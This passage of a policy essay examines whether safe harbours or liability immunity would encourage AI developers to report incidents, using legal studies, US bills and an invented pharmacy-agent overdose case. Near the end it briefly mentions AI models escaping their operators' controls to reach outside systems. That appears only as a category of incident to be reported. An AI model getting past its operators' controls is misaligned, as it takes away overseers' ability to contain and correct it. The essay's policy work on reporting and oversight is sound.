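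If a hospital tells a patient that it injured her but doesn't offer compensation, she usually has to hire a lawyer to get any. The disclosure has given her a reason to sue and some of the evidence. An offer gives her another way to get paid, and both sides can gain because they avoid most of the legal costs.

Suppose Ms Reyes would recover $200,000 in a lawsuit. Her lawyer would keep a third, leaving her about $133,000. Calder would spend another $60,000 on its defence, so the case would cost it $260,000. If Calder instead offered her $150,000 soon after the overdose and she accepted without a lawyer, she would be about $17,000 better off and Calder would save $110,000. Legal costs fell by about 61% in Michigan. Many patients' lawyers there also began to charge by the hour when the hospital had admitted an error, which is cheaper for the patient than giving up a share of the award.

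The offer also has to be large enough, because if Calder offered Ms Reyes only $20,000, she would have an admission of fault and a good reason to refuse the money. Calder also could not be sure of keeping its offer out of court. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 generally bars the use of settlement offers to prove liability, but only when the claim is disputed. If a company admits fault and the full amount of the harm at the outset, the rule may not apply because nothing is left in dispute.

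A company that makes offers to every victim will pay some who would never have sued, a cost the simple model omits. For Calder this might mean modest payments to thirteen patients who suffered little or no harm, which would be manageable. A developer whose chatbot gave bad medical advice to an unknown number of users could not estimate the cost of such a programme or even find everyone it owed.

The data-breach study by Romanosky and colleagues fits the same pattern. It linked offers of free credit monitoring to fewer lawsuits, but it too lacked random assignment.

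### Early warnings to shareholders

Research on securities suits shows that simply counting the lawsuits that follow a disclosure can be misleading. A company with poor results can warn investors before its scheduled earnings announcement or wait until then. An early warning might deter a suit, because fewer people buy shares at the inflated price and the company looks less like it was hiding something. It might also trigger one, because the share price falls at once.

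Earlier studies had mixed results, and some found that companies that warned early faced more suits. Such comparisons can mislead because companies with the worst news have the most reason to warn. Suppose, for example, that 100 companies have very bad news and 100 have mildly bad news. An early warning cuts the chance of a suit from 30% to 20% in the first group and from 3% to 2% in the second. Eighty companies in the first group warn, but only 20 in the second do. The 100 companies that warn will face about 16 suits, and the 100 that keep quiet will face about 8. Warning appears to double the risk, even though it cuts the risk by a third for any company that warns.

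Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), in *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?*, tried to correct for this. They estimated two equations together, one for how the risk of a suit affects disclosure and one for how disclosure affects the risk of a suit. They found no evidence that disclosure triggers litigation, and some evidence that it may deter certain types. Their method requires a factor that affects a company's decision to disclose but does not otherwise affect its chance of being sued. Such factors are hard to find, and a poor choice can bias the result.

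By contrast, *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015), the researchers' summary of their own study, reports that disclosure has been followed by higher litigation costs since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. They think the act may have discouraged companies from disclosing. This complicates the case for safe harbours, because Congress had included one in the act to protect companies' forecasts. One possible explanation for the higher costs is that the act also required investors to allege fraud in more detail before they could demand documents, which made companies' public statements more useful to them. The researchers caution that they studied only one consequence of disclosure.

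Evidence from companies' own behaviour is not much clearer. According to an American Accounting Association summary of one study, companies in the western states published fewer earnings forecasts after a 1999 ruling made securities suits harder to bring there, and more again after the Supreme Court largely reversed that standard in 2007. This suggests that managers disclose partly to avoid lawsuits. Another study found that companies disclosed less, and less precisely, after investors sued them, and concluded that managers blamed disclosure for the suit. Lowry, in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepts the finding but questions what it shows.

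The same selection problem could bias evidence about AI incidents in either direction. Disclosure would look safe if developers mostly disclosed harmless incidents, and dangerous if they mostly disclosed incidents that angry victims were about to reveal, regardless of its real effect on claims.

### Polluters who report themselves

Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds, promptly discloses and corrects a violation can avoid some or all of the punitive part of the fine.

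In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators scrutinized companies less after they reported their own violations. This seems warranted, since companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. However, a 2008 version of the study found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases and less scrutiny at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at facilities with a history of problems, so a regulator that trusted every company that reported itself would trust some that had not changed.

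Companies mostly reported minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that regulators found, and questioned the EPA's claim that the policy was a success. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports that they examined all the cases in the policy's public files from 1994 to 1999, and that over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. A factory risks little by admitting that it forgot to file a form, because no neighbour will sue over that, whereas one that has poisoned a well faces claims that the EPA cannot waive.

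These studies measured how regulators responded and how companies behaved afterwards. They support the idea that disclosure can lower the cost of dealing with a regulator. They did not measure private lawsuits, so they don't show whether disclosure lowers the chance of a suit. For a serious AI incident, a suit is likely to be the larger cost.

### Research on AI incidents

No comparable study of AI incidents seems to exist, with data on claims against companies that disclosed and companies that did not. The existing work is theoretical. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and how easy its system will be to audit. Regulators in the model can punish the vendor only if they have evidence, and the vendor controls much of that evidence, so it has a reason to meet only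 the visible requirements.

Incident reports change this by giving the regulator evidence that the vendor cannot easily suppress. The vendor expects to pay more in penalties, so it spends more on preventing harm. On this account, a rise in liability after reporting begins does not necessarily mean the reporting system has failed. But the result depends on the regulator receiving reports, and a company that can choose whether to report may stay silent to avoid the added liability.

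As with data breaches, a good empirical study would have to compare disclosed incidents with similar ones that companies kept secret. Researchers who studied data-breach notices could use the fact that states adopted notice laws at different times. States are also adopting AI reporting laws at different times, but this will help researchers less because the laws cover only a few large developers that sell the same models everywhere. Liability insurers are better placed to make the comparison because they can see claims that settle privately and may hear about incidents that never become public. The apology-law study was possible only because one insurer gave researchers that kind of data.

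## How could a safe harbour encourage reports without excusing the harm?

Fear of lawsuits probably keeps some companies from reporting AI incidents, but barring those lawsuits would leave injured people to bear the loss. Researchers have proposed safe harbours to encourage companies to report incidents. Some legislators have gone further and offered immunity for the harm itself, mostly in return for published safety documents rather than incident reports.

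### What researchers have proposed

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues explained that liability can discourage testing as well as reporting, because a company that must disclose its safety tests may run fewer rigorous ones. They suggested safe harbours against "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework", modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation.

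A statute would need clearer wording than that. The phrase plainly covers a pharmacy that sues Calder for passing on confidential order data. But the patient whose dose doubles in June would use Calder's March report to prove notice, and Calder could argue that this part of her case also arises from its participation.

Kolt and colleagues also wanted penalties for companies that deliberately or negligently misreport. Only developers that contributed reports would receive other developers' reports. Competitors might see a damaging report without the company's name on it, but the government would know who had sent it.

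*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites some evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Bommasani and colleagues therefore thought that reporting might work better if governments combined it with safe harbours or other incentives. They also suggested exempting a developer from some mandatory reports if it tested its product enough before release and published a summary. That would reward testing, but the regulator would hear less about failures the tests missed.

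Zaheed Kara's September 2026 GovAI brief, which followed the intrusion into Hugging Face, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. Under the same package, developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, and developers would have to plan repairs and show that they had made them. A pilot makes sense because nobody has measured how protection affects claims over AI incidents, and a government can end the pilot if companies take the protection and report nothing useful.

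*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different kind of safe harbour, for outside auditors and researchers who may fear that a developer will sue them over a critical finding or suspend their accounts. The protection would depend on responsible disclosure and good practice, and it should not leave both the developer and the auditor free of liability for harm. Developers could provide much of this protection by contract, without waiting for legislation. A contract would not solve Calder's problem, because Calder's promise not to sue a researcher would not stop Ms Reyes from suing Calder.

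### Bills that offer immunity for transparency

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, is a Senate bill that would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for errors made by products that licensed professionals use to serve clients. The immunity would not cover a developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. In return, the developer would have to publish the product's technical description and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and warn professionals about known ways it fails. If the developer discovered a material new type of failure, it would have 30 days to update these documents. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity for any later harm that the missed update caused.

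The update rule comes close to a safe harbour for disclosing incidents, but the bill would also excuse the harm. A pharmacist is a licensed professional, so the bill might cover Ms Reyes's overdose if a pharmacist had used the agent while exercising professional judgment. Calder knew about the unit error in January and would not qualify for immunity if its documents left the error out. If they described it clearly, and releasing the agent was not reckless, Ms Reyes could probably sue only the pharmacist or the pharmacy.

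Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and leaves professionals responsible for their advice, according to her office's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). That is accurate, though patients rarely choose which software their pharmacist uses. The bill tracker PolicySoup lists the *RISE Act of 2025* as still in committee.

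California's SB 813 started with a similar bargain. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the March 2025 version offered civil immunity for harm from an AI product if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified the product. The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection more narrowly, as an affirmative defence to certain claims.

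Legislators then rebuilt the bill around a state commission that would choose independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reported the bill's approval on 31 August. It described the bill as a framework for outside safety assessments and did not mention immunity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a tracking page, lists the bill as signed into law, but it dates the signing five days before MLex's report, so the listing may be wrong.

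Illinois considered the widest immunity of the three. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on each new model. The bill did not require developers to report incidents, so a developer could have kept its immunity while hiding every failure it discovered after release.

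The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused through certain weapons or autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Oddly, a developer whose carelessness helped someone seriously injure 99 people with a chemical weapon would have faced ordinary claims, but could have been immune if 100 people were injured.

OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic supported a rival bill with an incident reporting system, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who said that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as he described it, was broader than the bill, which left most claims unaffected. SB 3444 was still in committee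 in late March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires transparency and reporting and mirrors the laws in California and New York, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### Deciding what the protection covers

Near misses are the easiest place to start, because there is no victim who would lose out if the report were protected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that most policy definitions of an incident exclude near misses because they require harm to have already happened. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary database at NIST, modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots.

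A later victim could still lose proof that the company knew of the danger, so the protection should depend on whether the company tries to fix the error it reports. If Calder had reported the January error as a near miss and then released the agent unchanged, Ms Reyes should be able to use that report to prove that it knew of the danger. If Calder had fixed the error and a different one had hurt her, she would have little need for the report. Under this condition, a company that did nothing about a repeated failure would lose the protection, but one whose honest attempt at a repair did not work would keep it.

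Protection that binds only regulators takes nothing away from victims, and it may be enough to encourage a report if the company is mainly worried about a fine. After an injury like Ms Reyes's, the lawsuit matters more, so a statute would have to cover private suits too to have much effect on Calder's decision.

A deadline stops a company from waiting to see whether anybody finds out and reporting only when a journalist calls. But a short deadline also produces bad first guesses. Legislators could require a bare notice within 72 hours and a full analysis a month later, and protect both, so that a company could correct its early account without plaintiffs using the contradiction against it.

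Both the RISE Act and SB 3444 withhold immunity from reckless developers. Any immunity needs that exclusion, but it is less suited to a use bar. When Calder writes its report, it cannot know whether a court will later find the January decision reckless. If that finding would remove the protection, Calder's lawyers would tell it to leave out the January decision, which other developers could learn the most from. A use bar does not excuse anyone from liability, so legislators can leave recklessness to be decided at an ordinary trial and withhold the bar only from companies that lie in the report, send it late or fail to act on it.

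GovAI's requirement to repair the fault also fits well with a use bar, if the company first preserves the evidence. Calder should save the faulty version of the agent before installing the second check, because Ms Reyes's expert may want to test it. She should also be able to get the order logs, the January results, the agent's instructions and the engineer's testimony. Calder should have to tell her and the other thirteen patients directly that the agent doubled their doses, because they can't use a right to evidence if they don't know they have a claim.

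### Two safe harbours for the same overdose

Suppose Congress had passed one of two laws before Calder's agent misread the fourteen orders, and Calder meets that law's conditions. The first law, a narrow use bar, keeps the report out of evidence in damages suits, but requires Calder to tell the patients what happened and leaves every other record available to them. The second, a broad immunity, blocks all claims over a reported incident unless the company was reckless.

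Using the same invented figures, Calder expects to pay $154,000 if it keeps quiet. If it reports without protection, four more patients sue, each patient's chance of winning rises from 70% to 75%, and Calder expects to pay $225,000.

Even if the use bar brings the patients' chances all the way back to 70%, it removes only $15,000 of the $71,000 that reporting adds to what Calder expects to pay. Calder still expects to pay $210,000, because the four additional patients now know what happened to them. A safe harbour could remove the other $56,000 only by keeping those patients from learning what happened or by blocking their claims.

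A company that cared only about money would therefore stay silent under the use bar unless silence carried its own risk. Suppose the failure has a 20% chance of coming out anyway, and if it does, the four patients sue and the government fines Calder for hiding it. Reporting becomes cheaper if the fine is above $224,000, because a 20% chance of paying that fine and the extra $56,000 in claims has an expected cost of $56,000. Without the use bar, the fine would have to be above $299,000. In this example, the bar makes a reporting duty easier to enforce but can't replace it.

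With the immunity, no fine is needed to encourage reports, because a company that reports pays nothing. Ms Reyes would lose a claim with an expected value of at least $140,000. She could still sue the pharmacy, which might then have to pay for a mistake in software it did not write. Whether the pharmacy could recover the money from Calder would depend on their contract and on whether the immunity covered contract claims.

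The exception for recklessness might not help her much either. To get past a motion to dismiss, she would need facts suggesting that Calder's managers knew of the danger and ignored it. The best such fact is in the report's sentence about January, but she may not be allowed to see the report, and a court could dismiss her case before discovery began. A law granting immunity with this exception would also have to give victims early access to basic facts, or the exception would mostly help people who already had a leaked document.

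Other developers learn about the unit error under either law. The immunity would probably produce more and franker reports, because companies would have less to fear. But it would also give them less reason to prevent harm. Suppose that in January Calder could have installed the second check for $50,000, and estimated a 30% chance of an incident like the one in March without it. Under the use bar, Calder would have expected to pay 30% of $210,000, or $63,000, so the check would have been worth buying. Under the immunity, the same incident would have cost Calder only the expense of reporting it. A competitor that had bought the check would have gained no legal advantage from it.

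| | Narrow use bar | Broad immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Calder | Keeps the report from the jury; expects to pay $210,000 | Pays nothing unless it was reckless |
| Ms Reyes | Keeps her claim, the logs and the testimony; cannot show the jury Calder's own explanation | Must prove recklessness or sue the pharmacy |
| The other thirteen patients | Learn what happened and can sue | May learn what happened but cannot sue over carelessness |
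| Other developers | Learn about the error; careful companies still face fewer claims | Probably get more reports; careful companies lose their legal advantage |

### Does a use bar take too much from victims?

The use bar would put Ms Reyes at a disadvantage, because she would need an expert to tell the jury what Calder's report already explains. Supporters of a bar can answer that Calder might never have written the report without one, a problem already familiar from data breaches. That answer is weaker if the law already requires the report, because it would then exist anyway.

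A statute could reduce the loss by separating facts from analysis. Calder would have to give its patients an unprotected statement of the product version, the dates, the number of wrong doses and any earlier occurrence of the error. The statute would protect only Calder's explanation of the causes and its proposed repairs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a related solution to privacy problems, in which the level of detail depends on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the failure or for a court. Its standard public version would use fixed categories instead of narrative text, which would make reports easier to count. But another developer would learn much less from "wrong output, medical" than from a description of how the agent confused the units.

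Companies may also file reports to shelter documents, as some plaintiffs accused hospitals of doing. A use bar should therefore cover only what a company writes for the report, so that attaching an old test result doesn't protect it. A company could still put its only root-cause analysis in the protected report. The victim's expert would then have to redo the analysis, which is possible only if the company has kept the right model version and logs. GovAI's recommendation that regulators specify what data developers must preserve would therefore matter as much to injured people here as any exception to the bar.

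The more serious objection to broad immunity is that companies will take less care. Supporters can reply that unclear liability slows the use of helpful products, a finding in the RISE Act, and that someone else, such as a professional, remains responsible. But the professional usually cannot retrain the model or see its tests. Brundage and colleagues think the case for shielding developers is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a system and even the best practices could not plausibly have prevented it. They warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in return for a shallow audit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes a similar point about a framework under which a federal evaluator could test models but not block their release. It treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the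 other duties.

### If reporting is mandatory, why offer anything?

A government could require reports and fine companies that do not send them. The calculation for Calder partly supports this approach, since a fine for silence did more than the use bar. But a fine works only if the government can discover that a company failed to report, and with many AI incidents only the developer has the logs. A duty to report also secures only the minimum that the law specifies. California can punish a developer for not filing the short statement it requires, but not easily for leaving out an engineer's suspicion about the cause.

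The two approaches can work together. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation rules as proof and suggests similar rules for serious incidents under the AI Act. The comparison is imperfect because the people who report under the aviation rules, like American pilots, do not pay the damages themselves. Some advocates of compulsory reporting also want protection. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) calls voluntary disclosure structurally inadequate, but its proposed mandatory system includes confidentiality protections.

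A broad duty to report can also bury regulators in reports of little use. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly inclusive criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise", and advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and expanding it after regular reviews. They also cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file many of the reports, says that confusing incident reporting with general information sharing can produce systems "too broad to be actionable".

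This advice conflicts with GovAI's call to make near misses reportable, including those inside the company. Testers deliberately provoke failures, so a developer might record thousands of near misses in a week, and a regulator would learn very little from reports of them all. But California's narrow definition left out the intrusion into Hugging Face, one of the most informative incidents of 2026. A duty limited to injuries would not cover similar events until one of them hurt somebody.

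Legislators could require reports of injuries and of models that get past their operators' controls and reach outside systems, and leave other near misses to a voluntary channel with a use bar. Developers would then choose which near misses to report, and some would send trivial ones to look cooperative, much as polluters mostly disclosed paperwork violations. The agency could discourage this by protecting only reports that identify a cause or a fix that other developers could use. Applying that test would require judgment, and a company would want to know whether its report qualified before sending the details. The agency could decide from a short description without names, and protect that description even if it rejected the report.
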